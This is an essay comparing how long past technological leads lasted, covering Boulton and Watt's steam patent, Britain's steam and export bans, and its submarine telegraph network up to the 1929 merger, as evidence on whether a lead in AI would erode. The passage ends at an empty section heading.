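# How long past monopolies on key technologies lasted, and what that says about a lead in AI

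## What a technological lead is and why past leads are compared with AI

A technological lead is the time by which one firm or country is ahead of the next in what it can make or do. Britain had one in steam engines, American companies had them in telephones and computers, and for a few years after 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. People who think about artificial intelligence have recently gone back to these cases because they worry, or hope, that whoever builds the most capable AI could turn a head start into power that nobody can take back. The past cases should give some idea of how long a head start lasts and what ends it.

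Many readers of that history conclude that an AI lead will erode, probably before anyone can use it to take lasting power. They reason that leads in general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that most of the economy comes to use, have always eroded.

The China analyst Dan Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, and he points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb either. He makes the argument in his 2025 letter, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, rejects the argument because the first developer to automate AI research might pull far enough ahead to entrench its advantage. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how one country could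 end up with more than 99% of world output. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, sets out both views and leaves open which is right.

A companion essay to Sytsma's report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, states the premise as "History's commanding technological leads have always eroded." It then gives two examples, British machinery and American semiconductors, which is little support for "always". "Eroded" is also a weak word, because a lead that lasted eighty years fits the claim as well as one that lasted four.

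The argument ends with a separate claim about timing, which compares how long the leader stays ahead with how long the leader needs to secure a position that would survive losing the lead. Market histories measure the first duration but provide little evidence about the second. Someone could therefore accept the histories of steam and semiconductors and still think a five-year lead is long enough to secure such a position.

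A good deal of money and policy already rests on the belief that a lead in AI will last. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a dominant narrative in Washington in which the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any task a human can) wins a durable and possibly permanent lead. It says this belief drives hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that an all-out race driven by such expectations is a serious danger to American security. If leads in AI erode as the older ones did, much of that racing will gain a lead of only a few years.

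### General-purpose technologies and reference classes

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, by the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. Many other industries use such a technology as an input, it has a lot of room for technical improvement, and improving it makes research in the industries that use it more productive. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this last property innovational complementarities. For example, a better electric motor helps the people who design machine tools. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet as historical examples.

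We can't tell from the definition alone whether a lead in a general-purpose technology should be short or long. Complementarities spread the gains to all users, most of whom aren't the leader. But the National Science Board also ties these technologies to network effects, where an input becomes more valuable as more people use it, and network effects tend to keep people with the supplier that already has the most customers.

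A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely something new is, or how long it will last. An insurer, for example, prices a new driver's policy based on other new drivers. Estimates about AI depend heavily on the choice of class, and people make that choice quickly. General-purpose technologies, which many industries use as inputs, are the obvious candidate. Nuclear weapons don't meet that definition, but Wang compares AI with them anyway, presumably because his subject is states and military power. Even in that context, the comparison is hard to interpret. Roggeveen replies that getting the bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War.

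Selective memory also biases any such set of past leads. Leads that lasted a few months leave little for historians to find, so the recorded cases overstate how long a typical lead lasts. There is an opposite bias too, because a lead that ended makes a better story than one that became the normal state of affairs.

AI may differ from other general-purpose technologies because it could speed up research on AI itself. Steam engines raised the productivity of research in other industries, but they did very little of the work of inventing better steam engines. Most people who reject the historical argument have this difference in mind.

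### Four things people call a lead

When someone claims that a company or a country "leads" in a technology, the claim can be about at least four different things.

The simplest kind of technological lead is a better product, such as an engine that burns less coal or a model that solves problems no rival model can. Another is a dominant share of the market. Economists call it a monopoly when one supplier controls all or most of a market. A monopoly can last for decades after the supplier's product stops being the best, or end while it is still the best on sale.

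A chokepoint is an input or route that rivals need and one party controls. The party that controls it may be small and may not make the final product. Reddy considers Britain's control of the submarine telegraph network a close analogue for AI. The cables preferentially landed on British territory, which put Britain at the centre of the world's information system.

Finally, a country can lead by using a technology more widely across its economy. Two countries may have equally good machines, but one may use them in ten times as many factories. According to a review in Jotwell, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention (the new language model) from innovation (a legal research tool that runs on it) and diffusion (the slow social process by which law firms in general adopt the tool). In a slide deck on the World Bank's website, Narayanan advises policymakers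 to promote diffusion rather than innovation.

"Diffusion" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Economists who expect leads to erode use it to mean the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, from the leader to others, which shrinks the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to mean the spread of AI through a country's own economy, which builds a lead if it happens quickly. Calling the second sense "wider use" avoids the confusion and leaves "diffusion" for the spread to rivals.

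A country can lose its lead in one of these four senses and keep it in another. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, while American export controls restricted the chips that Chinese laboratories could buy. The American lead had nearly vanished in the first sense but was intact in the third, because the controls were still in place. According to the companion essay to Sytsma's report, an efficiency gain that closes a gap in capability does not necessarily close the gap in deployment, and certainly does not close the gap in infrastructure. People who announced that week that the American lead was over and people who replied that it was as large as ever could both have been right, because they could have meant different kinds of lead.

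In his model of competition between a leading and a following bloc, Sytsma distinguishes gaps in the quality of the technology, in how intensively each bloc deploys it, and in the hardware each has to run it on. These gaps affect one another, so a bloc can lose ground on quality while income from its other advantages continues to pay for more hardware. He leaves out market share because his actors are whole economies.

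### Firms and countries

A firm's lead is over its competitors, including those in its own country, while a country's lead is over other countries and can last even if none of its firms stays in front for long. In an article on the computer industry, the IMF (2025) credits American antitrust policy with forcing IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware and with breaking up the telephone monopoly AT&T, which left room for start-ups such as Apple and Microsoft. It says Japan's looser competition rules protected established conglomerates and slowed the move to software. Whether antitrust deserves that much credit is debatable, but the United States kept its lead even as its leading firms lost theirs.

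The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argues from this sort of history that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive. It wants governments to remember this when AI companies ask for support in the name of beating China. The institute is not neutral in that debate, but the IMF's comparison with Japan suggests the same conclusion.

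Countries and companies also differ in what they could do with a lead. 80,000 Hours estimates that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Its largest example is Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world economy of $110 trillion. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of everything Walmart buys from suppliers, and GDP does not count such purchases twice. A firm is also subject to a government that can tax it, sue it or take it over, while a country has no such authority above it. To gain lasting power, a firm would therefore have to work through its own state or get around it.

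Academic work is divided in the same way. Sytsma observes that industrial economists have studied the advantages of firms that move first but haven't traced the effects through a whole economy. Models of how technology spreads between countries compare whole economies, but they don't specify how long the first mover's head start lasts. Neither literature offers a ready-made figure for how long a national lead lasts.

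### How leads erode

Diffusion is the quietest way for a lead to end. Followers learn from exported machines, from engineers who emigrate or train foreigners, and from published science. Leaders seldom stop this because they often gain from each transaction.

Imitation takes deliberate effort by a rival, who either buys the product and takes it apart or learns that such a product is possible and develops an independent version. The second route is hard to block because every sale or demonstration shows that the product is possible.

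Antitrust is the law and court action that governments use against monopolies, including orders to license patents or split up a company. It applies only to firms, so it can't break up a country's lead, and it may lengthen that lead by opening the market to newcomers.

Espionage, the theft of a leader's secrets, matters most where the leader has shut off other ways for a rival to learn them, as with nuclear weapons. Nobody can directly observe how many years it saves the rival, because nobody can rerun the rival's programme without the stolen papers.

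Displacement by a newer technology differs from all of these because no rival needs to catch up. The leader can still make the best product of its kind while customers switch to another kind. Something like this happened to IBM's mainframe business when small computers arrived.

Sytsma assumes that forces like diffusion and imitation together shrink a gap in technology quality by 15% a year. He took the rate from the accounting of research spending, where a standard assumption is that the stock of past research loses 15% of its value each year. If nothing else affects the gap, its size in logarithms after *t* years is the starting gap multiplied by e^(−0.15*t*). A leader whose technology began twice as good as the follower's would be about 1.4 times as good after 4.6 years and about 1.2 times as good after nine. His simulations allow for rates from 30% a year of shrinkage, which halves the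 gap in 2.3 years, to 50% a year of growth, which represents AI that improves itself. Because the 15% figure describes how research loses value and doesn't come from observing leads, it deserves less trust than a set of dated cases would, but it is still a useful expectation to compare the cases with.

### Two measures, and the trouble with dates

Two measures can be used to compare cases as different as a cable network and a computer company. Time to rival is the number of years from the start of a lead until someone else supplies an equal product or capability. Time to lost majority is the number of years from the start of a lead until the leader holds less than half of the market, or of the installed capacity where there is no ordinary market.

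The first measure, time to rival, tracks how long the leader has the better product, and the second tracks how long it keeps the dominant share. The two can differ greatly for the same leader, because a rival may arrive early and then spend decades failing to win customers who have contracts, trained staff and equipment that fits only the old supplier. When a patent stops a rival from building a machine it could otherwise have built, time to rival reflects the length of the patent more than the difficulty of the engineering. Few people expect patents to hold back AI laboratories or governments in the same way.

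Both measures need a starting year. It could be the year of the invention, the patent, the first sale, or the first clear dominance, and these may be decades apart. Mokyr, in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, calls the steam engine a product of both British and Continental ingenuity, which makes it awkward to date a British lead from the invention. He also writes that few people doubted British primacy by the time of the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851, but Britain had clearly held that primacy for a long time by then.

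The last year of a lead is no easier to identify. A gap that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year never reaches zero, so someone has to decide how small a gap counts as equality. The choice of measure matters even more. According to Works in Progress, American industry was already 50% more productive per worker than British industry in 1870, when Britain's economic model seemed to have reached maturity. Britain's lead in output per worker was over, though a visitor to Manchester that year would not have believed it.

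Market share has a similar problem, because it depends on how the market is defined. A company may have nine-tenths of the market for large computers but a third of the market for all computers, and lawyers in antitrust cases often argue over which definition to use.

Finally, some leads are still running in 2026, so only their minimum length is known. Leaving them out of the average will make leads look shorter than they are.

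## Steam engines: Watt's patent and Britain's lead, 1769 to 1843

From 1775 to 1800 the Birmingham firm of Boulton and Watt had the exclusive right to the most economical steam engine in general use. Britain as a whole also led every other country in building and using steam engines, and that lead lasted longer. The firm's lead ended on a date its rivals had known for twenty-five years, while Britain's faded over several decades despite laws Parliament had passed to protect it.

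### Watt's condenser and the 1769 patent

Mine owners began buying Thomas Newcomen's engine in the 1710s to pump out floodwater. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The jet also cooled the cylinder, so the engine wasted steam reheating the metal at every stroke. Coal mine owners could tolerate the waste because they had coal at the mine.

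James Watt, a Glasgow instrument maker, found the remedy in the mid-1760s while repairing a small Newcomen engine. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel that could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot, which saved a great deal of coal.

Watt got his patent in January 1769 but had no successful full-size engine until 1775. In May of that year he and his partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, obtained an Act of Parliament that extended the patent to 1800, giving it a term of thirty-one years instead of the usual fourteen. Edmund Burke spoke against the extension as an unnecessary monopoly. In *James Watt*, Boldrin and Levine (2008) attribute the partners' success to Boulton's political connections. The two economists oppose patents in general and use Watt's as their main example.

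Boulton and Watt made few engines themselves. Customers bought most of the parts from independent makers, and the partners oversaw the assembly. Their income came from a royalty of one third of the value of the coal that the engine saved, compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. The royalty earned them the most where coal was expensive. Fifty-six of the firm's engines went to Cornwall, where the copper and tin mines had to bring in their coal by sea.

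Most of the steam engines built in Britain between 1775 and 1800 were not Watt's. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) counts 479 Boulton and Watt engines from that period and 616 of Newcomen's type, which gives the firm 44% of the combined total. Its real share was probably a little lower, because a count from the firm's own papers finds only 449 engines and some builders used neither design. Local millwrights could build Newcomen engines, which remained a sensible purchase where coal was cheap.

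### Whether the patent held steam back

Patents hindered Watt before they hindered anyone else. Newcomen's engine moved too unevenly to drive machinery. The simplest solution was a crank with a flywheel, which James Pickard had patented in 1780. Watt had to devise a clumsier gear instead, and his firm adopted the crank only when Pickard's patent expired in 1794.

The firm then spent much of the 1790s in court. According to *William Symington and James Watt's Patent*, Watt kept a close watch on his competitors and called them "hordes of pirates". The best known was Jonathan Hornblower, who in 1781 had patented an engine that passed its steam through two cylinders in turn and also used a separate condenser. He lost in court in 1799 and had to pay a large sum in back royalties.

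Boldrin and Levine argue that episodes like this one halted progress in steam engineering for a generation. They say that Hornblower's engine was better than Watt's, and that other inventors, including Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf, held back their improvements until 1800 for fear of the same treatment. They add that Boulton and Watt stopped their employee William Murdoch from developing a high-pressure steam carriage. Boldrin and Levine estimate that the patent delayed high-pressure engines by about sixteen years.

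They also report that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent, and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it expired.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. According to the book's notes, the lower figure covers the forty years from 1760, so it starts nine years before the patent and fifteen before the first Watt engine. The higher figure rests on an estimate for 1815 that is the average of the figures for 1800 and 1830. On the book's numbers, total horsepower grew about 5% a year in both periods, from about 5,000 in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800 and then to roughly 165,000 in 1830, the total implied by the 1815 estimate. The later decades added more horsepower mainly because they started with more. The 1815 estimate has also changed a good deal, from 210,000 horsepower in an earlier draft, *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, to 100,000 in the book.

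Their evidence on fuel is better. Engine efficiency hardly changed while the patent lasted, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Bessen and Nuvolari give a similar account of Cornwall in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*. Several engineers there tried to improve on Watt's design, but the firm strictly enforced its patent, which led to a period of stagnation.

George Selgin and John Turner, also economists, have disputed this history since their first reply, *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006). In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), they accept that high-pressure engines came only after the patent expired, but they blame other causes for the delay, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. The belief had some basis. According to Grace's Guide, a reference site on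 British industrial history, Watt himself had given up on high-pressure steam partly because the boilers of the day might burst.

Selgin and Turner suggest that the monopoly may have sped up the development of high-pressure steam engines. Trevithick's engine released its used steam into the air and needed no condenser, so anyone who wanted to avoid Watt's royalty had a reason to try it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much Watt's patent covered. He had claimed an engine driven by the force of steam alone, as well as the condenser. *Intellectual Steam* (Langlois 2010) summarises Selgin and Turner's argument that English law did not allow patents on general ideas, so the patent covered the condenser and little else. Langlois, an economist sceptical of broad patents, finds this persuasive. But the courts were still considering Watt's patent in 1799, and an engineer with a high-pressure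 design in 1785 could not have known how narrowly they would read it.

Scholars also disagree about licensing. Boldrin and Levine quote the economist Frederic Scherer, who concluded that the firm's refusal to license other engine makers "clearly retarded" improvements. Bottomley's *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (2021) uses new archival material to argue that the partners went to court reluctantly and were ultimately willing to license. Both accounts could be right if the firm granted licences only late.

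Watt's patent could not have held back the Industrial Revolution by a decade or more, as some have claimed, because his engine added too little to the economy. Langlois cites Nick von Tunzelmann's calculation that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented it. The narrower claim that the patent slowed the search for fuel economy in Cornwall is plausible, but the big gains began a decade after the patent lapsed, and something else had happened by then.

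### Cornwall's engine reports

Boulton and Watt benefited from the end of their monopoly. New makers such as Fenton, Murray and Wood competed mostly on price, while Boulton and Watt kept their prices up, took more orders than before and began to make engines in earnest. By one estimate, the firm had already broken even in 1783, seventeen years before the patent expired.

The technical lead moved to Cornwall. In 1811 the county's mine owners and engineers started a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, under Joel Lean, a respected mine manager. It listed the engines at work in the county, with their design, how their owners ran them and how well they performed, so anyone could see whose engine was best and copy it. The measure of performance was "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot for each bushel of coal.

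Trevithick built a high-pressure engine with a condenser at the Wheal Prosper mine in 1812. He did not patent it, and its layout became the standard for Cornish engines. Bessen and Nuvolari find that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell below 1% between 1813 and 1852, when its engines were the best in the world. The top engines passed a duty of 40 million in the 1810s and 80 million by the late 1820s. When the East London Waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine in 1838, its engineer Thomas Wicksteed tested it against a Boulton and Watt engine. He measured a duty of 90.8 million for the Cornish engine and 40.0 million for the Boulton and Watt.

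Bessen and Nuvolari use a simple model to explain why firms would share on that scale when doing so could help rivals undercut them. While old and new methods coexist and users of the new method can produce only a limited amount, high-cost producers still set the price. A neighbour who learns to pump more cheaply therefore makes more profit without reducing what anyone else earns. In Cornwall, the number of workable mines and the supply of skilled engineers limited production. The model doesn't fit perfectly, because Cornwall produced about two-thirds of the world's copper until 1830 and must have had more than a minor influence on its price. But because the number of mines was more or less fixed, a better engine at one mine would not have flooded the market.

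Outside Cornwall, British factory owners largely ignored the Cornish improvements. Watt's low-pressure engine remained the usual choice in English mills until the late 1840s, almost fifty years after others could lawfully improve on it. Some engineers refused to believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the physics of his day that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, although Cornish engines had been doing so for years.

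### Britain's bans and the people who got round them

Parliament was trying to keep industrial skills in Britain before Watt was born. A law of 1719 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and punished anyone who tried to entice them, according to a book extract from Grove Atlantic. Parliament was then worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers. After 1750 its concern shifted to textiles, and further Acts banned the export of tools and machines.

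The French government had begun paying for technology that France had not invented. John Holker, a Catholic and Jacobite from near Manchester, worked for it for several decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes him learning how English industries worked, obtaining samples of tools and products, and persuading experienced workmen to move to France. Written instructions were poor in the eighteenth century, so the surest way to steal a process was to bribe someone who practised it.

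The bans did not hold. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concluded from the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the effort, that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. Parliament dropped the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Between those dates, a mechanic who knew a machine's design could lawfully emigrate, but he could not take the machine with him. Many manufacturers had disliked the policy all along because it lost them foreign customers and gave other countries a reason to develop their own machines.

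Britain enforced its export bans weakly by modern standards. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, notes that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure it. The post contrasts this with American controls on technology exports to China, which even many foreign firms carefully obey for fear of penalties. The failure of the British bans is therefore weak evidence that controls on AI chips will fail, and stronger evidence about controls on knowledge that people carry in their heads.

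William Gilmour, a mechanic who had worked with textile machinery in Scotland, reached New England in 1815, nine years before Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating. He built a power loom that became the standard American design. He could not make it run until a weaver who had worked on English looms showed him how. American mills had the drawings and the capital within a few years, but mechanics who could build and maintain the machines stayed scarce for about two decades.

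### Building engines and using them

Foreigners learned to build steam engines fairly quickly. Marten Triewald, a Swede who had worked on Newcomen engines in the north-east of England, went home and built one at the Dannemora mine in the 1720s, without much success. In France, the Périer brothers bought a Boulton and Watt engine to pump water from the Seine, had it running at Chaillot in 1781 and later made copies. The Spanish engineer Agustín de Betancourt looked at Watt's newer double-acting engine in London in 1788, worked out how it must function, and described it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, and the Périers were soon building that type too.

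It took longer elsewhere. In the United States, Oliver Evans was making high-pressure engines in Philadelphia soon after 1800, about when Trevithick was doing so in Britain, but Robert Fulton still ordered the engine for his 1807 steamboat from Boulton and Watt. In Belgium, John Cockerill founded the large engine works at Seraing, near Liège, in 1817. His father was a Lancashire mechanic who had moved to the Continent to build textile machines.

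How widely steam engines were used depended more on the price of coal than on knowledge. Early engines burned so much coal that they were profitable only where it was cheap, which included Britain's coalfields but not much of France. French engineers studied British engines closely for decades, but French industry bought few of them. In 1810 France had far less steam horsepower than Britain, mainly because of the cost of coal rather than the ability of its engineers.

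High-pressure engines changed this because they used much less coal. Woolf's former partner Humphrey Edwards took the two-cylinder design to France in the 1810s, and by one contemporary estimate about 300 of these engines were at work there by 1824. The design became standard in French factories during the 1820s, at least twenty years before English mills took up high-pressure steam. French manufacturers paid around 36 shillings a ton for coal in the 1830s, while an English mill owner who already had a low-pressure engine might reasonably keep it if he paid less than about 7 shillings a ton. In 1841 the engineer Grenville Withers told a parliamentary committee that English engines were losing their reputation abroad because they used so much coal.

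France still had far less total steam power than Britain, but by then French makers sold the better engine for factory owners outside the coalfields.

### How long the two leads lasted

Boulton and Watt's time to rival was 25 years counting from the first successful engine in 1775, or 31 counting from the 1769 patent. Nearly all of that was due to legal protection. Hornblower had patented his engine by 1781, though it may not have been the improvement that Boldrin and Levine consider it, because a second cylinder gains little at the low steam pressures of the time. Time to lost majority does not apply, because the firm had a monopoly on the best design but never built half of the country's engines.

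How long Britain's lead lasted depends on what counts as a rival. The Périers built copies within about a decade of Watt's first engine. The French industry's standard engine became as good as the British one in the 1820s, some fifty years after Watt's first engine and more than a century after Newcomen's. It is harder to date when Britain lost its majority of the world's steam power, because nobody counted the world's engines at the time. The usual nineteenth-century estimates put the United States, with its many steamboats, ahead of Britain in total horsepower by 1840. On those figures, Britain lost its majority within 65 years of Watt's first engine.

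Nuvolari and colleagues summarise research showing that steam contributed only modestly to British productivity until at least the 1830s, by which time the French, Belgians and Americans were all building good engines of their own. Britain later became the leading industrial power, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes to how widely its industries used iron machinery rather than to any monopoly. The Royal Navy had won command of the sea with sailing ships, before it adopted steam.

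Parliament did try to keep other countries from getting the machines and the people who could build them. In cotton, this failed while Britain was still well ahead. By 1833, ten years before the export ban ended, American mills had driven British coarse cloth out of the US market with the help of a heavy tariff.

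## Submarine telegraph cables: Britain's control of the network, 1851 to 1929

Britain had a firmer hold on the submarine telegraph than on engines and looms, because Parliament could not stop mechanics from emigrating with what they knew about those machines. Knowing how to make a cable was only a small part of having a network. A rival also needed a scarce insulating material, special ships, a great deal of money, and permission to land cables in other people's territory.

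A British company laid an unarmoured insulated wire under the English Channel in 1850, which failed, and an armoured cable in 1851, which worked. The first cable across the Atlantic, laid in 1858, failed after about a month. A lasting connection came only in 1866, when the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship in the world, laid a cable from Ireland to Newfoundland. British companies then reached India in 1870, Australia in 1872 and New Zealand in 1876.

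### What a rival needed

Telegraph companies could string bare wire between poles on land, but an undersea wire needed good insulation. Cable makers used gutta-percha, the latex of a tree that grew only in Malaya, Borneo and Sumatra, according to Invention & Technology's *The Cable Under The Sea*. An Atlantic cable in 1915 used about 360 pounds a mile, according to the Commercial Cable Company's *How submarine cables are made, laid, operated and repaired*, so a 2,000-mile crossing took more than 300 tons. Although Sumatra was Dutch, King's Collections' *Submarine telegraphs* says Britain had a virtual monopoly of access to gutta-percha, as well as of the technology and the capital.

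One London firm, the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company (Telcon), dominated cable making and laying after it was formed in 1864. Its first chairman, John Pender, later founded several operating companies. According to the Atlantic Cable website, these eventually ran 160,000 miles of cable, most of it from Telcon. In 1896 British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships, which also repaired cables.

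Geography also helped Britain, whose empire had suitable landing points for cables almost everywhere. Nineteenth-century engineers could not amplify a signal partway along a cable, and the longer the cable, the more the pulses blurred together. Companies therefore split long routes into sections and put staff at each landing point to receive messages and send them on. Cowan's *The Story of Cable and Wireless* describes Pender's main route as going through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea to Aden and Bombay, then overland to Madras and by sea to Penang and Singapore. In the Pacific, the stations were on Fanning Island and at Suva in Fiji.

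No company could bring a cable ashore without the local government's consent, and governments often sold that consent as an exclusive right. Pender's companies and their Danish partner held exclusive rights in China until the end of 1930. Britain attached conditions to its consent. *The Neutral Use Of Cables*, on Chest of Books, quotes the rules that English companies printed on their rate forms, under which government messages had priority, no station could employ foreigners, and the government could occupy the stations in wartime.

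Finally, cables were expensive. In about 1891 the world's 26 cable companies had a combined capital of $200 million and took in $16 million a year, including subsidies. In 1899 the Pender companies asked governments to promise not to subsidise any competing line between places the companies already served, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand.

### Britain's share of the world's cables

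Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable* reports that British firms had 56.2% of the world's cable length in 1908, compared with 19.5% for American firms and 9.4% for French firms. Other counts put the British share at about two-thirds in 1892 and 42.7% in 1923.

Some estimates are much higher. The historian Ahvenainen puts the British or British-owned share at about 80% until the First World War. According to an account from about 1891 on the Atlantic Cable website, private companies owned 107,546 of the world's 120,070 nautical miles of cable and were "nearly all British", which would put the British share close to 90%. That was probably an exaggeration, because American firms already had cables across the Atlantic.

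Much of the disagreement comes from companies registered in one country with owners in another. The American cable across the Pacific, which opened in 1903, belonged to a company registered in the United States, but British firms owned half of the company's shares and the Danish company owned a quarter. The cable therefore counts as American by registration but British by control.

Cable length is also a poor measure of Britain's share of the business. The North Atlantic cables carried the most traffic, and by 1911 two American companies, Western Union and Commercial Cable, already owned the busiest of them. That year Western Union leased the last two that were British-owned. Most of the Atlantic cables still came ashore in Ireland, Cornwall or Newfoundland, where British authorities could reach them. Headrick concludes that Britain's share of the mileage understates its military and political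 advantage and overstates its commercial one.

### How Britain used its position

Britain first used the cables against other countries during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when it censored telegrams to and from southern Africa, including those of foreigners. A New Zealand newspaper of June 1900, held by the National Library of New Zealand, said with some pride that the war had revealed a British monopoly of the great cable lines, and that other powers would probably be jealous. It added that private companies owned most of the cables but the government could commandeer them at any time.

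British officials worried that an enemy could do the same to them, so they wanted a route round the world that touched only British territory. They completed it in October 1902 with a cable from Vancouver Island to Australia and New Zealand. Private companies had little interest in such a long and empty stretch of ocean, so the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments paid for the cable. People called the route the All Red Line, after the colour of the empire on maps. By 1911, according to Futility Closet's *Small World* (2016), an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa.

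Germany was far easier to isolate. Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, Britain sent the cable ship *Alert* to cut the five German cables in the English Channel. These ran to France, Spain and the Azores, and from the Azores to America. Britain and its allies took over about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable during the war. They moved one Atlantic line to Brest for the French and joined another to the British network.

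After that, Germany had to send its overseas messages by radio, which British naval codebreakers could intercept, or over neutral countries' cables, many of which passed through Britain. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance and the return of Texas, Arizona and New Mexico if the United States entered the war. One copy of his telegram travelled over an American diplomatic line through London. Britain decoded it and showed it to the American government. GoCertify's *War and 'Censorship'* lists the resulting public anger among the main reasons the United States joined the war, though German submarine attacks on American ships mattered at least as much.

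### Rival cables

Around 1900, France and Germany both tried to escape British control by building their own networks. Headrick calls the effort hopeless, because cables cost too much and British ships could cut them in a war. Germany did master the technology. In 1901 its post office opened a cable between two ports in north China that a German firm, Felten & Guilleaume, had made and a German ship had laid.

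France and Germany could not solve the problem by building more cables. Their cables could carry messages as well as British ones in peacetime, but not when they would need them most, in a war against Britain, which had the strongest navy.

American companies, by contrast, had the customers, and from the 1880s they competed for the Atlantic traffic because it was profitable. Some Americans also resented depending on British cables. The article in Chest of Books describes the United States as being at an "embarrassing disadvantage" and expresses hope for more cables under American, or at least non-British, ownership.

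### Long-wave and shortwave radio

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian working mostly in Britain, opened the first commercial radio service across the Atlantic in 1907. His stations used long waves, which needed enormous equipment. The French station at Sainte-Assise, built after the First World War, had sixteen towers, each nearly as tall as the Eiffel Tower, and drew 1,000 kilowatts. A pair of transatlantic stations could cost $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable. Radio was a little cheaper, but storms interrupted it and anyone with a receiver could listen.

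Radio still gained ground quickly, mainly because the cables were full and stations were faster to build than cables. By 1923 the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which General Electric had founded with the US Navy's backing, was carrying 30% of North Atlantic traffic and 50% of Pacific traffic. The American government and General Electric had pushed Marconi's company out of the American market, and the British government hesitated to pay for radio when it already had cables to most of the empire. France had few cables and invested heavily in radio to bypass the British network. In 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of high-powered stations, France 3,150, the British Empire 700 and Germany 600.

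Headrick says that Britain had lost its predominance in world telecommunications by then. This is true of radio, but Britain still owned far more cable than anyone else, and Pender's old companies had few serious competitors outside the North Atlantic.

In 1924 Marconi sent experimental shortwave sets around the world, and receivers in Montreal, Buenos Aires and Sydney could pick up signals from England for 23.5 hours a day. A shortwave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station with the same reach and used a fiftieth of the electricity. By Headrick's figures, a pair of stations for an ocean crossing would have cost at most about $200,000, roughly one thirty-fifth of the price of an Atlantic cable. Shortwave could also send up to 200 words a minute, as fast as the newest cables.

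The British Post Office opened shortwave services to the dominions and India in 1926 and 1927, called beam services because their aerials concentrated the signal in one direction. A message to Australia cost four pence a word, a twelfth of the cable rate. Within six months, by Headrick's account, the Post Office had taken 65% of the cable traffic to India and Australia and half of the traffic across the Pacific. The Marconi Family, a wiki on Marconi's company, also gives 65%, but only for the cable companies' "social traffic", meaning private messages, so the total loss may have been smaller.

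### The merger of 1929

The cable companies were still making money when they asked for help. A review published by the U.S. Naval Institute soon afterwards found that their earnings had fallen only slightly and that the main worry was the future. The government-owned Pacific cable was in a more awkward position because its managers had begun laying a second cable when business was good, and before they finished its second section, the Post Office, another arm of the same government, started offering a much cheaper service.

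At the end of 1927 the chairman of the Eastern group, Sir John Denison-Pender, told the government that without help he would close the business and pay out the shareholders. He could not win a price war because, as he explained to shareholders in May 1929, the government would cut its radio rates again if the companies matched them (Sun (Auckland), *Grabbed Beam Radio*, 1929).

An imperial conference on the problem opened in London in January 1928. Before it reported, the cable companies and Marconi's company announced a merger, and the prime minister told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the government had no responsibility for its financial terms. The conference then recommended a single operating company for the empire's cables and radio. The company would lease the Post Office's beam stations for twenty-five years and would have to stay under British control, and the government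 could take over its whole system in wartime. The company began work in April 1929 as Imperial and International Communications and later became Cable and Wireless.

The merger let radio profits pay for cables that were no longer profitable, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. France abandoned its cables. Britain kept even barely used lines, such as one from Sierra Leone to Ascension Island, because radio messages were easy to intercept. The decision proved sound in the Second World War, when British cable messages stayed secret while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic.

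### Whether coercion ended the monopoly

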